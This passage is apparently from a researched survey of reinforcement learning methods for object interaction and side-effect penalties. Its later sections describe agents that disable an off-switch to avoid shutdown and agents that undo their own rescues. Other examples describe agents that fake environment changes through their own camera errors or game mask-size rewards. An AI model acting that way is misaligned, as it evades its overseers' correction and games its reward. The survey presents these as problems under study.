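An agent can also learn from interactions without a separate skill or reward for each one. In *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026) modified contrastive reinforcement learning by changing only which examples the agent trains on. Contrastive reinforcement learning trains a network to score how likely an action is to lead to a given goal. The network learns to give high scores to states that came later in the same episode and low scores to states from elsewhere. The agent then picks the action with the highest score for its goal.

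This works well for walking, where every action moves the body and the body's position is the goal. In air hockey, the robot's actions affect the puck only during contact:

next puck state = f₀(puck) without contact

next puck state = f₁(paddle, puck, action) during contact

The dynamics therefore switch suddenly between two rules. A network that learns one smooth pattern tends to blur the switch. Contact is also brief, so in most training examples the action does not affect the puck.

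Mistakes about the contact can also grow afterwards. If the network misjudges the direction of a shot by 5 degrees, the puck is almost 9 centimetres off after one metre, enough to miss a goal with a radius of 6 centimetres. More generally, Shen and colleagues prove that an error e in predicting the effect of the contact becomes A₀ᵏe after k further steps, where the matrix A₀ describes one step of free movement. Their proof covers a single contact followed by free movement and treats each part of the motion as approximately linear.

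Their remedy, interaction-weighted resampling (IWR), chooses more of the later states from moments near contact. Each candidate gets the weight

weight = ε + exp(−|d − c| / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the robot and the object in that state, c is a contact distance that the designer supplies, and ε is a small constant that keeps every state available. Suppose c is 0.12 metres and 2σ² is 0.1. Ignoring ε, a state at exactly that distance has a weight of 1, one at 0.22 metres has 0.37, and one at 0.52 metres has 0.02.

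The listed setting for air hockey is 2σ² = 30. If distance is measured in metres, a state one metre from the contact distance would get 97% of the highest weight, so the weighting would hardly matter. The experiments may have scaled the distance differently.

The table compares IWR with ordinary contrastive learning and with CRTR, which works like IWR but without the contact weights. The first two rows score how long the agent kept a ball inside a target, and the others show success rates.

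| Task | Contrastive | CRTR | IWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball to a random target | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| The same with smaller balls | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Robot picks up and places an object | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Robot pushes an object | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Simulated air hockey | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Air hockey with simulated noise and delays | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Air hockey with a real robot | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

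Shen and colleagues report that IWR outperformed the best competing method in simulation by an average of 19.8%. That figure covers only the ten tasks in which IWR did better, and including pushing, where it did slightly worse, lowers the average to 17.8%. Most of the gain comes from the first three tasks in the table, which require precise control and which an agent rarely completes by chance.

The real robot received no further training after the simulation. It attempted each of 20 goals and reached 5 (25%) with ordinary contrastive learning and 12 (60%) with IWR. Shen and colleagues describe it as the first real robot that can hit chosen goals in air hockey. If the two policies were equally good, IWR would have at least 12 of the 17 successes about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The improvement was much larger than in the matching simulation,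 apparently because the IWR agent hit the puck repeatedly while the others often hit it only once.

The contact distance doesn't have to be exact. The researchers deliberately set it larger than the true distance, and agents still beat CRTR at half or double that setting. But distance is a poor guide to influences that don't depend on touch, such as a switch that turns on a light across the room. It also can't distinguish a hit from a near miss. A learned detector like the one in COInS could in principle replace it, although that detector also relied on distance during training.

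### Separate objects, a workable order and few pairs

All of these methods need separate variables for each object. In the main experiments, a simulator or a tracking system supplied these variables, so the agents didn't have to find the objects in images.

COInS also needs the objects to form a chain, because it always looks for something that the most recently controlled object can affect. This suits a pushing task, where the action moves the gripper and the gripper moves the block, but not a kitchen, where the agent must control both the pot and the stove to cook a meatball and neither has to affect the other. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of COInS in their household tasks to this chain requirement.

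The early links must also occur by chance. The COInS researchers wanted to test picking up and placing an object, but random movements almost never produce a grasp. Even contact between the gripper and the block occurred only about once in 1,500 random steps. SkiLD has a milder version of this problem, since it can't target a graph until the agent has produced it.

The 102 objects in the researchers' version of Breakout (a paddle, a ball and 100 blocks) form 10,302 ordered pairs, each a possible interaction. COInS avoids most of them by testing only pairs that start with the latest object in the chain. This works when only a few pairs matter, but a warehouse full of movable boxes would have many relevant pairs and no obvious order.

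An arrow between two objects can also be too coarse to describe their interaction. For example, a gripper pushing a block and a gripper lifting it both produce an arrow from gripper to block. SkiLD's variant numbers might separate the two, but they aren't guaranteed to. The COInS paper suggests future work on distinguishing kinds of interaction between the same two objects.

### Subgoals that check only a few features

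In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (September 2026) present a method that builds skills without a list of objects or a fixed order of control. They object that most skills are meant to recreate an entire state. A robot that has learned to grasp a cup on a cluttered table may then need a new skill whenever somebody moves a plate.

The agent looks for a sudden rise in novelty, which it estimates with a network that approximates a count bonus. It compares the most novel state with a familiar one from around the same time, then resets one feature at a time to its familiar value. Suppose the novelty is 0.9 after the agent picks up a key. If putting the key back lowers it to 0.3, and moving the agent back lowers it only to 0.85, the new skill's goal includes the missing key and ignores the agent's position, so the agent can use the skill in other situations.

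Resetting features one at a time can fail when either of two features is enough to make the state novel. If a missing key and an open door would each do this, resetting one leaves the novelty high because of the other, so the method keeps neither. Bagaria and colleagues also use a version that estimates each feature's average contribution across many combinations of features.

They tested the method with images in MiniGrid's KeyCorridor, a visual version of Taxi and Montezuma's Revenge. It outperformed agents without skills and agents whose skills checked the whole image. Unlike COInS and SkiLD, it selects features because they are new, without testing what changed them. A monster's position in an unusual corner could therefore become a goal, even if the agent could not make the monster go there again.

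## Learning objects and symbols from images

Most of the methods described so far start from a list of objects and their positions, which a simulator can supply directly. An agent that sees only a camera image or a game screen has to work out this list from pixels, and its mistakes can look like changes in the environment.

### From pixels to rules in Arkanoid and Pong

Cardone, Ghisolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe a system from the Politecnico di Torino that turns video frames into objects and rules, and then rewards an agent for the changes it causes. They tested it on simple versions of Pong and Arkanoid, a game much like Breakout in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy 24 bricks. The system works in four steps:

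1. A neural network labels every pixel as ball, paddle, brick or background. A program groups the pixels into patches, each with a position, shape and size.
2. The program links patches in consecutive frames into lasting objects. It prefers links between patches that are close together, have similar shapes and move as expected.
3. It looks for events that regularly come just before a change in an object's properties, and writes each pattern as a rule.
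4. It groups objects that vary in the same ways and follow the same rules into classes.

Most rules have the form "new value = a × old value + b". When the ball touches something below it, its new vertical velocity is −1 times the old one. When the player presses the up arrow in Pong, the paddle's new position is its old position minus 2. In Arkanoid, the system also learned that a brick disappears when the ball touches it. It learned rules for the paddles only when it received the key presses along with the video.

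The links between patches are often ambiguous, so the system keeps several interpretations and scores them. An interpretation scores higher if it is simple and leaves few changes unexplained. For example, a single change of velocity explains a bounce better than a separate jump in every frame. The system keeps low-scoring interpretations for a while before deleting them, in case later frames support them.

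The published class of bricks lists 19 objects, not 24. Cardone and colleagues don't explain the gap, but a brick the ball has never touched behaves exactly like a piece of wall, so the system would have had no basis for telling them apart.

The system needs some human help to find objects. The researchers trained the first network on generated frames in which every pixel was correctly labelled, and they used the known shapes of the game's objects to correct its output. People supplied the grounding as labelled images instead of code that reads the game's state.

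### Rewarding events and causal impact

The agent is a DQN that receives a list of object properties instead of an image and never receives the game score. Its reward can combine several parts. The causal impact bonus is the distance between the state that followed the action and the state the rules predict would have followed if the agent had done nothing. A curiosity bonus rewards errors in predicting the next state, and an event-density bonus rewards the amount of change in the state.

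Suppose the distance covers only the paddle's position and the ball's vertical velocity, and the ball is falling at 1 pixel per frame. If the agent moves the paddle 2 pixels while the ball is far away, the distance is 2. If the same move gets the paddle under the ball just in time, the ball's velocity becomes −1 instead of 1, so the distance is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8. But if the paddle is already in place and the agent keeps still, the ball bounces as it would have done anyway, and the distance is 0. Corcoll and Vicente rejected the comparison with doing nothing for this reason.

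| Reward in Arkanoid | Games won | Average bricks destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Game score, learning from pixels | 100% | 24.00 |
| Causal impact | 83% | 21.17 |
| Causal impact and curiosity | 99% | 23.98 |
| Causal impact and event density | 100% | 24.00 |
| Keeping the paddle aligned with the ball | 53% | 20.21 |

The last row shows a reward that the researchers designed by hand. With this reward, the agent learned to stay close to the ball without clearing the bricks.

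Event density probably helped because it also rewards the bounces that causal impact misses. In Arkanoid, a player who keeps the ball in play causes most of the changes and also wins, so rewarding any change does little harm. In a busier environment, the same bonus could reward an agent for changes it didn't cause.

The agent with intrinsic rewards needed about 2,500 episodes to reach the level that the pixel agent reached in about 100. The two agents had different inputs and rewards, so the comparison doesn't show whether the object description sped up or slowed learning. Cardone and colleagues also did not compare their reward with RND, ICM or a count bonus.

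They then changed the game without retraining the agent. It still played almost perfectly when the ball was five times as large and the number of bricks was different, and new colours had no effect. But a larger ball is easier to hit, so that test may have been easier than the original game. In Pong, the average survival time rose from 1.2 to 13.3 seconds over more than 5,000 episodes, but this was a single training run. In a preliminary experiment, the system reused its wall and ball classes from Pong when it moved on to Arkanoid.

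The agent may not have learned from video at all. Ghisolfo (2026) explains in her master's thesis from March 2026, *Design and Development of a Framework for Extracting Interpretable Symbolic Knowledge*, that nobody had yet turned the learned rules into a playable game, so the agent trained in an ordinary simulation. A program read the numbers the agent needed directly from the simulation's variables. The conference paper, four months later, describes the agent's input as coming from the symbolic module, so the set-up may have changed. If it did not, errors in reading the video never reached the agent, and changing the colours could not have affected it. The results are better evidence for the reward than for the claim that video can supply the objects.

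### Slots

Slot-based networks learn to separate objects without labelled pixels. Such a network has a fixed number of vectors, called slots, which compete to represent different regions of an image. The network learns by reconstructing the image, or features of it, from all the slots together. This is easier when each slot covers one coherent thing, so the slots tend to represent separate objects, though the network does not name them.

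Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues tested whether slots that separate objects more cleanly help an agent plan in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (August 2026). In their main task, PushT, a disc has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. They took versions of one slot network from different points in its training, used each to train a model that predicts future slots, and had the same planner choose actions with each model. Success rates had correlations of 0.96 and 0.94 with two measures of how well the slots separated the objects. The gains levelled off once the slots were good.

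These correlations don't prove that separating the objects caused the success, because they come from successive stages of training, during which other qualities of the vectors probably improved too. A comparison of two networks also suggests that separating objects helps. The agent succeeded 84.7% of the time with SlotContrast, which gives each object its own slot, and 74.7% of the time with VideoSAUR, whose slots split objects and mix them with the background.

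The study also found that hiding whole objects during training, as *Causal-JEPA* does, helped only with the weaker slots, and only when the model also received the agent's position directly. With SlotContrast and no position reading, hiding one slot lowered success from 84.7% to 72.0%, and hiding two lowered it to 34.0%. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that hiding objects had encouraged the model to rely on the position reading rather than on interactions between objects.

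They then changed the appearance of PushT without retraining. With new object colours, the slot model kept the highest success rates. The success rate of DINO-WM, which divides the image into a grid of patches instead of objects, fell moderately, while that of a model trained from scratch to represent the whole image as one vector collapsed. DINO-WM and the slot model both build on networks already trained on large image collections, so the slot model probably owes much of its robustness to those networks and not to the slots. Every model failed when an object's shape changed, because a new shape also moves differently when pushed.

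A network can score well at separating objects overall but have a problem with the object that matters. In a second task, a robot arm moves a small cube. The large arm dominated the measures of slot quality, so they started high and were poor indicators of success. The network also put the arm and its shadow in the same slot.

### How a perception error becomes a false effect

Another weakness of VideoSAUR for measuring effects is that its training does not ensure that a slot stays with the same object from one frame to the next. For example, if a key stays in column 2 and a ball stays in column 5, the network may still swap their slots in the second frame.

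| | First frame | Second frame | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | key, column 2 | ball, column 5 | 3 columns to the right |
| Slot 2 | ball, column 5 | key, column 2 | 3 columns to the left |

A program that compares the frames slot by slot registers two movements that never happened. A RIDE-style distance over the column numbers is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2, while a real one-step move by the agent gives a distance of 1. If the program treats slot 1 as the key, it also deletes two true statements about where the objects are and adds two false ones.

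Checking what caused the change doesn't necessarily help. The Torino system's rules would predict that both objects stay where they are if the agent does nothing. The second frame contradicts this, so the agent would receive a causal impact bonus for the whole error. Corcoll and Vicente's method has the same problem, because the swap affects the observed outcome but not the predicted outcomes of the other actions. C-BET could make the problem worse at first, because it gives high rewards for rare changes, including rare swaps. The interaction test in COInS is safer, because no object's state helps predict a random swap.

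The program can correct the error in the example by matching the slots again before comparing them. If it keeps the original order, the squared distances add up to 9 + 9 = 18. If it pairs old slot 1 with new slot 2 and old slot 2 with new slot 1, they add up to 0, so it chooses the second pairing and finds no change. Seven slots have 5,040 possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Nazirjonov and colleagues used it to compare VideoSAUR's predicted slots with the goal. SlotContrast didn't need it, because it is trained to keep each slot on the same object.

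Matching can also create errors when objects look alike. Suppose two identical balls are in columns 2 and 3, and between two frames the agent lifts the first over the second and puts it down in column 4. The true pairing has a total squared distance of 2² + 0² = 4. Pairing column 2 with 3 and column 3 with 4 gives 1² + 1² = 2, so the program reports that both balls moved one column, when in fact one ball moved two.

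Random errors mostly make the reward noisy. Errors that the agent can trigger are more dangerous, because the agent can learn to produce them. For example, if slots tend to swap objects when a robot's arm blocks the view, a robot rewarded for change may learn to wave its arm in front of the camera. This is a version of the noisy-television problem in which the noise comes from the agent's own vision system.

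The Torino system can discard an interpretation that later frames keep contradicting. This protects the rules from a single bad frame, but the agent may already have received a reward for the false event. Waiting a few frames before giving the reward would avoid many such mistakes, since most swaps and missed detections don't last. But it would also delay the reward and miss real changes that reverse quickly, such as a light that flashes once.

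### Variables that the agent can control

Instead of looking for objects, a network can look for variables that the agent's actions change separately. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, give the example of a lamp with one switch for power and another for the colour of the light. Pressing one switch at a time and comparing the result with doing nothing shows that power and colour are separate variables. Their method, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), uses the ratio

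ratio = P(next image, given the action) / P(next image, given no action)

Suppose the lamp is off and set to warm light. It turns on with probability 0.9 if the power switch is pressed and 0.1 if it isn't. The setting stays warm with probability 0.95 in both cases. The ratio for "on and warm" is (0.9 × 0.95)/(0.1 × 0.95) = 9. The colour terms cancel, so the ratio depends only on the power. ACF trains a network to estimate such ratios as sums of terms, one for each coordinate of its learned vector. This encourages each coordinate to match one variable.

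The researchers prove that the method can recover the variables, though the proof requires that each variable has at least one action that changes it and that the learned solution is sparse, meaning that each action's ratio depends on at most one coordinate. The recovered variables may be in a different order and smoothly rescaled. Moving one cell could therefore change a coordinate by 0.1 at one end of a room and 0.5 at the other, so the coordinates can show that something moved but not reliably how far.

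In tests with images from Taxi and two MiniGrid environments, ACF separated the variables better than the earlier methods. In DoorKey, the hardest of the three, the best-matching coordinate accounted for an average of 57% of the variation in each true variable. Without the training term for the ratio, ACF's central idea, the figure was 51%. Each version had five runs, and results varied by several points between runs, so this is weak evidence that the term made much difference in DoorKey.

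ACF did not recover the door's vertical position, because the door stays in one place throughout an episode. This matters little for measuring effects, since the agent can't move the door, but it matters more for rules, because the agent has to know where the door is to open it. The method is also limited to changes that a single action can make, and it has trouble with things that move together. In Taxi, the passenger can move only with the taxi, so their positions are never fully independent. A box that the agent pushes would cause the same problem.

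### Masks from a vision-language model

The third alternative starts from the task. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prompts a language model to list the objects that matter for a task description, such as "open the microwave door". The model outputs "microwave door handle". A vision-language model, which links text to images, then produces a mask of the handle's pixels in each view from the robot's wrist camera.

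The agent's network learns to reconstruct the mask from the camera image instead of receiving the mask as input. The intrinsic reward is the reconstruction error, capped at 1. Unfamiliar views of the handle are harder to reconstruct than empty views, so the reward draws the robot towards the handle. The network keeps separate representations for views with and without the object, because the robot has to search when the object is out of view and act when it is visible. After training, the robot no longer needs either of the other models.

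The masks were often poor. Mao and colleagues scored each mask by dividing the area it shares with the correct mask by the total area the two cover. If each mask has 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150 = 0.33. The average score was 0.91 for lifting a block, 0.66 for a light switch, 0.23 for the microwave, 0.17 for a cabinet and 0.007 for a stove knob. CDE still had higher success rates than the other methods on every task except the cabinet, which all methods handled well. When artificial errors left the masks 25% accurate, CDE succeeded at least 70% of the time on every task.

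The knob result is surprising, because the robot can't learn much about the knob from masks that almost never cover it. The reward may have worked there mainly as a general bonus for unfamiliar views. Some bonus was important. When the researchers tested individual components, agents succeeded 88% of the time across the five tasks with the full method and 44% without the intrinsic reward.

An agent given a simpler reward for the number of pixels in the mask moved the camera to make the object look bigger instead of using it. CDE's reward avoids this because it shrinks as views become familiar. The policy from the simulator also worked on a real robot arm, which lifted the block in 8 of 10 attempts without further training.

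CDE tolerates bad masks partly because it never has to compare an object's state before and after an action. It rewards unfamiliar views of the object rather than changes to it. A reward for opening the microwave would have to distinguish a moving door from a moving camera, and the same mask errors would probably distort that reward more.

### Discovering actions and the meaning of relations

Symbols can describe actions as well as objects. *Predictability-Based Curiosity-Guided Action Symbol Discovery* learns action symbols for a simulated robot arm. Each movement is a list of 12 numbers giving three points in space and the state of the gripper at each. A network compresses these numbers into three true-or-false values, which allow up to eight symbols, and uses them to predict how far the object will move. Movements with similar effects therefore tend to share a symbol.

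At each step, the robot considers 2,000 random movements and tries the one whose effect is most uncertain. After 10,000 steps, it had found six kinds of action: pushing in three directions, pulling, grasping, and picking up and placing. With random exploration, it found three. A version that learned only from movements with large effects found four, but not grasping or placing. Plans that used the symbols reached the goal in 82% of tests with one object, compared with 56% for the large-effect version and 13% for random exploration. With two objects, the figures were 59%, 38% and 9%.

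Looking for uncertain effects worked better for this purpose than selecting large ones. But an object that rolls unpredictably could still hold the robot's attention, as in the noisy-TV problem. The simulator supplied the object's size and type, so the experiment did not test vision.

Relations need grounding too. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, point out that "left of" means different things in different Atari games. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only on the same platform, while in Seaquest a submarine can be left of a diver at any depth. GRAIL trains a small network for each relation, which takes the distance and direction between two objects and returns a truth value between 0 and 1. A language model first writes a general definition of the relation as code. Training then rewards the network for agreeing with this definition and for helping the agent score,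 and the reward for agreement can shrink over time. Without the definition, the network could swap "left" and "right", a reasoning shortcut of the kind described earlier.

In versions of the games without enemies, the learned relations worked almost as well as definitions written by experts. In Kangaroo, agents scored 3,625 with GRAIL, 3,683 with the experts' definitions, 910 with Claude 4 Sonnet's unchanged definitions and 1,280 with relations learned from reward alone. With GPT-4o in place of Claude, agents scored 3,540 with GRAIL and 1,112 with the unchanged definitions.

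The results in the full games were mixed. In Kangaroo, the GRAIL agent had the highest score (8,155) but reached the goal only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the agent with expert definitions. In Seaquest, the agent with expert definitions scored highest but never rescued all the divers, while the GRAIL agent did so about once per episode.

Some learned relations were also wrong. In Kangaroo, "on ladder" tended to be true near the top platform even for ladders further down, probably because reaching the top earned so much reward. A program that measured effects with this relation would record that the agent had climbed onto a lower ladder when it had only reached the top. Such false effects can occur even when object positions are exact, as they were here, since they were read from the game's memory. GRAIL was also given the list of relations and the rules that use them, so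 it learned only what the relations mean.

### Absolute and relative positions

Even perfect object positions can be a poor input for an agent. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues argued that agents should receive positions relative to an anchor, an important object that is usually the player. Suppose the player and an item are both in row 1, with the player in column 0 and the item in column 5. If they move to row 3, columns 4 and 9, all their coordinates change, but the item is still five columns to the player's right, so an agent given relative positions only has to learn once to go right.

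They tested this on 13 Atari games, with scores scaled so that 1 is human level. The same network scored 0.54 with absolute positions and 1.10 with relative ones. An agent that learned from pixels scored 0.69, which was better than the network with absolute positions. When the researchers shifted the whole scene, the agent with absolute positions lost half its score, while the agent with relative positions lost almost nothing. Performance also depended on the choice of anchor. In a game of tag, the agent made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as anchor, but only 0.7 with a randomly moving distractor.

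Relative positions can make an agent's movement look like an effect on its environment. If the agent takes one step to the right while ten objects stay still, all ten shift one column left relative to the agent, producing ten apparent effects. An error in locating the agent also produces apparent effects, even when nothing has moved. A designer could avoid this by giving the policy relative positions but measuring effects in a fixed frame, much as C-BET gives the policy one view and uses a different view for comparisons.

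Derstroff and colleagues also ran a test similar to a slot swap, in which they shuffled the order of the objects in the input. Shuffling did not affect a network that treats the objects as an unordered set, but a network with a fixed place for each object lost 85% to 93% of its score. Swapped slots therefore need not affect a policy, but they still affect a reward that subtracts one slot from the next.

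### Learned and supplied objects compared

A learned object representation can keep some advantages of a supplied one. Good slots support planning and tolerate new colours, and GRAIL's relations came close to the experts' definitions in the simpler games. But most of these experiments skipped the hardest part, which is finding the objects in images. GRAIL and the relative-position agents read objects from the game's memory, and the Torino agent may have done something similar. The most direct test would be to compute the same reward for effects in the same task, once with learned objects and once with supplied ones, and none of the experiments did this.

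Objects and symbols learned from images are most likely to lose the advantage of describing the same event the same way every time. To describe an agent picking up a key consistently, a learned representation has to follow the key through the whole action, including when the agent's hand covers it. Slots and ACF's coordinates also have no names, so someone has to find out which one represents the key before a rule can refer to it.

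Unlike a rule, a reward can work without names for the objects if the network tracks them reliably and the program counts changes instead of measuring their size, since the scale of a learned coordinate may be arbitrary. Tracking only a few objects, as CDE does, also makes the network's task easier, but designers then have to know in advance which objects matter. In arcade games, a program can read the objects from memory, so a supplied list remains better than learning them from images. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has no such list, so it is more useful there to compare a reward based on learned objects with one computed from the whole image, which also responds to shadows and camera movement.

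## Measuring side effects that should be avoided

A measure of change can also serve as a penalty for side effects, which are effects that the task doesn't require. For example, the owner of a robot that carries a box across a room doesn't want it to break a vase on the way, even if the reward covers only the box. Designers can't list every possible side effect in the reward, so several teams have looked for a general penalty. Such a penalty would help distinguish desirable from undesirable impact, a problem that RIDE left open.

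### What to compare the current state with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward as

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The function d measures how far the current state is from a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Choosing the baseline is difficult, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already pointed out.

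The obvious way to measure an agent's side effects is to compare the environment with its starting state. This works if only the agent changes the environment. But in one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can never restore the starting state. If the agent is penalized for this, it has a reason to take the dish off the belt before the person can eat.

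Another baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for it. However, this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work. Suppose the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would now be broken, so the agent receives a penalty at every step for the intact vase. After collecting the reward, it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

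*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids offsetting by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by reversing it. This stepwise baseline needs an addition for delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on a moving belt does no damage at first, and by the time the vase breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. The program therefore simulates what would happen after the action and after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on, and the vase breaks only in the first simulation.

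Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent compared with this baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Under the stepwise baseline, an idle agent is also never penalized, even if it lets a vase fall that it could have caught. Corcoll and Vicente rejected the comparison with doing nothing for a similar reason, but research on side effects uses it partly on purpose, because it keeps the agent from interfering with other people's changes. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, this research uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance.

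### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure the options that an action removes. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy for getting there, where N is the number of steps it takes. If γ is 1, this is simply the probability that the agent can get from x to y at all. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

d = average over states y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)

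Suppose an agent has to go from A to B. The shortcut breaks a vase, and a detour doesn't. There are four possible states, the agent can walk back and forth, and γ is 1.

| State | Reachability from the baseline (agent still at A) | After the detour | After the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at A, vase intact | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent at B, vase intact | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent at A, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
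| Agent at B, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average loss | – | 0 | 0.5 |

The detour incurs no penalty because the agent can still reach every state. If γ were below 1, walking would also incur a small penalty because some states would be further away.

A simpler penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so the penalty is no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. The relative reachability penalty grows with further damage, but the increases shrink quickly. If each vase can break separately, every broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach. The first adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth less than 0.001, so an agent that has already broken several has little reason to avoid breaking the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than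 others, which might reduce this problem.

"Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability" tested combinations of baselines and measures in three small grid worlds, with 20 runs each. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability led the agent to remove the sushi. With the inaction baseline, most versions led it to put the rescued vase back. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability performed well in all three environments, including one where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. An agent without any penalty scored 0 with the box, but 0.8 out of 1 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, so the failures in those two environments were mostly caused by badly designed penalties.

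The researchers chose β from eight values using a performance score that already included the side effect. A designer who doesn't know which side effects to expect couldn't do this. The exact measure also requires computing the reachability of every state from every other state, or 100 million pairs for 10,000 states.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), replaces states with auxiliary rewards, which are extra goals that the agent never has to pursue. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue them:

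penalty = sum over auxiliary rewards i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

scale = sum over auxiliary rewards i of Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the agent's expected return from auxiliary reward i if it takes action a in state s and then acts to maximize that reward. In the vase example, suppose one auxiliary reward gives a point for every step that ends with the vase intact, and another gives a point for every step that ends with the agent at A. The discount factor is 0.9, so a point at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

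| Action | Q for the intact vase | Q for being at A | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Step around the vase | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Step through the vase | 0 | 9 | 11 | 0.55 |

With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the agent receives a penalty of 0.03 for stepping around the vase and 0.37 for breaking it. Leaving A carries a small penalty because returning takes a step.

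The researchers generated their auxiliary rewards by giving every state a random value between 0 and 1, unlike the reward for intact vases in the example. Breaking a vase makes many states unreachable, so it lowers the best attainable value for most of these rewards. In a test with a crate that could get stuck in a corner, five random rewards were enough.

Unlike relative reachability, AUP also penalises increases in what the agent can achieve. If a designer is about to switch the agent off to correct a mistake, the agent can achieve more by disabling the off-switch than by being switched off, so a penalty for losses alone would allow it to disable the switch.

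The next table shows which versions had the best possible outcome in five grid worlds. The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline.

| Method | Doesn't wedge the crate | Doesn't bump into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Doesn't put the vase back | Doesn't block a delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with simulated futures | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
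| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized increases, so the table is better evidence about those two choices than about the difference between states and auxiliary rewards.

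The successful version used a perfect model to simulate nine steps. A version without simulation disabled the off-switch, because after one idle step the agent could still disable it on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.996, the auxiliary values were 250 for disabling the switch and 249 for doing nothing, a difference of 1. Comparing disabling the switch with being shut down would have given a difference of 250.

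### Asking which features may change

If the state consists of named features, an agent can ask the user which ones it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features into free ones that the agent may change, locked ones that it may not, and unknown ones. The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user gives permission, and looks for the best policy that changes only free features.

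Asking about everything would annoy the user, so the agent first works out which answers could affect its plan. In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a building with a carpet, three boxes and three doors. Only the carpet, two boxes and one door are worth asking about, because no optimal plan would change anything else whose status is unknown.

The agent then chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose it can ask about only one feature. The quickest path takes 4 steps and dirties the carpet, another takes 6 steps and moves a box, and a third, which it knows is safe, takes 10. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user says no but would have allowed it to move the box, which wastes 10 − 6 = 4 steps. If it asks about the box, the worst case wastes 10 − 4 = 6 steps. It therefore asks about the carpet.

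In 1,500 random 6 × 6 grids with ten carpets, the method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, but faster. A simpler greedy method often did as well with questions about very few features, but it fell furthest behind when the agent could ask about four of ten relevant features. Each grid had at least one safe path. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020) covers the case where the agent doesn't know a safe policy at the start and has to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

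### Planning around other agents' goals

When the state is symbolic, a program can count the facts outside the goal that a plan changes. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) does this by adding bookkeeping actions to an ordinary planning problem. After reaching its goal, the planner has to check off every fact outside the goal. Each changed fact adds a penalty of 1 and each unchanged fact adds nothing, so the plan with the lowest total penalty has the fewest side effects.

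They also count two kinds of harm to others, namely goals that another agent can no longer reach and existing plans that no longer work. In their example, a robot truck leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter oily cells. The direct route to a factory cuts a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon from a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells, and with a better route it blocks only one of these goals.

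The next table adds up their results for ten problems. It leaves out two versions of one problem that only added irrelevant objects.

| What the planner minimises | Changed facts | Blocked plans (of 52) | Blocked goals (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the task | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Blocked plans | – | 11 | – |
| Blocked goals | – | – | 1 |

Changing fewer facts did little to help the other agents. In the truck problem, the planner changed 13 facts instead of 17, but all three animal goals remained blocked. In another problem, the plan that changed fewer facts blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left open. To do better, the planner needed a list of goals or plans that the other agents might have.

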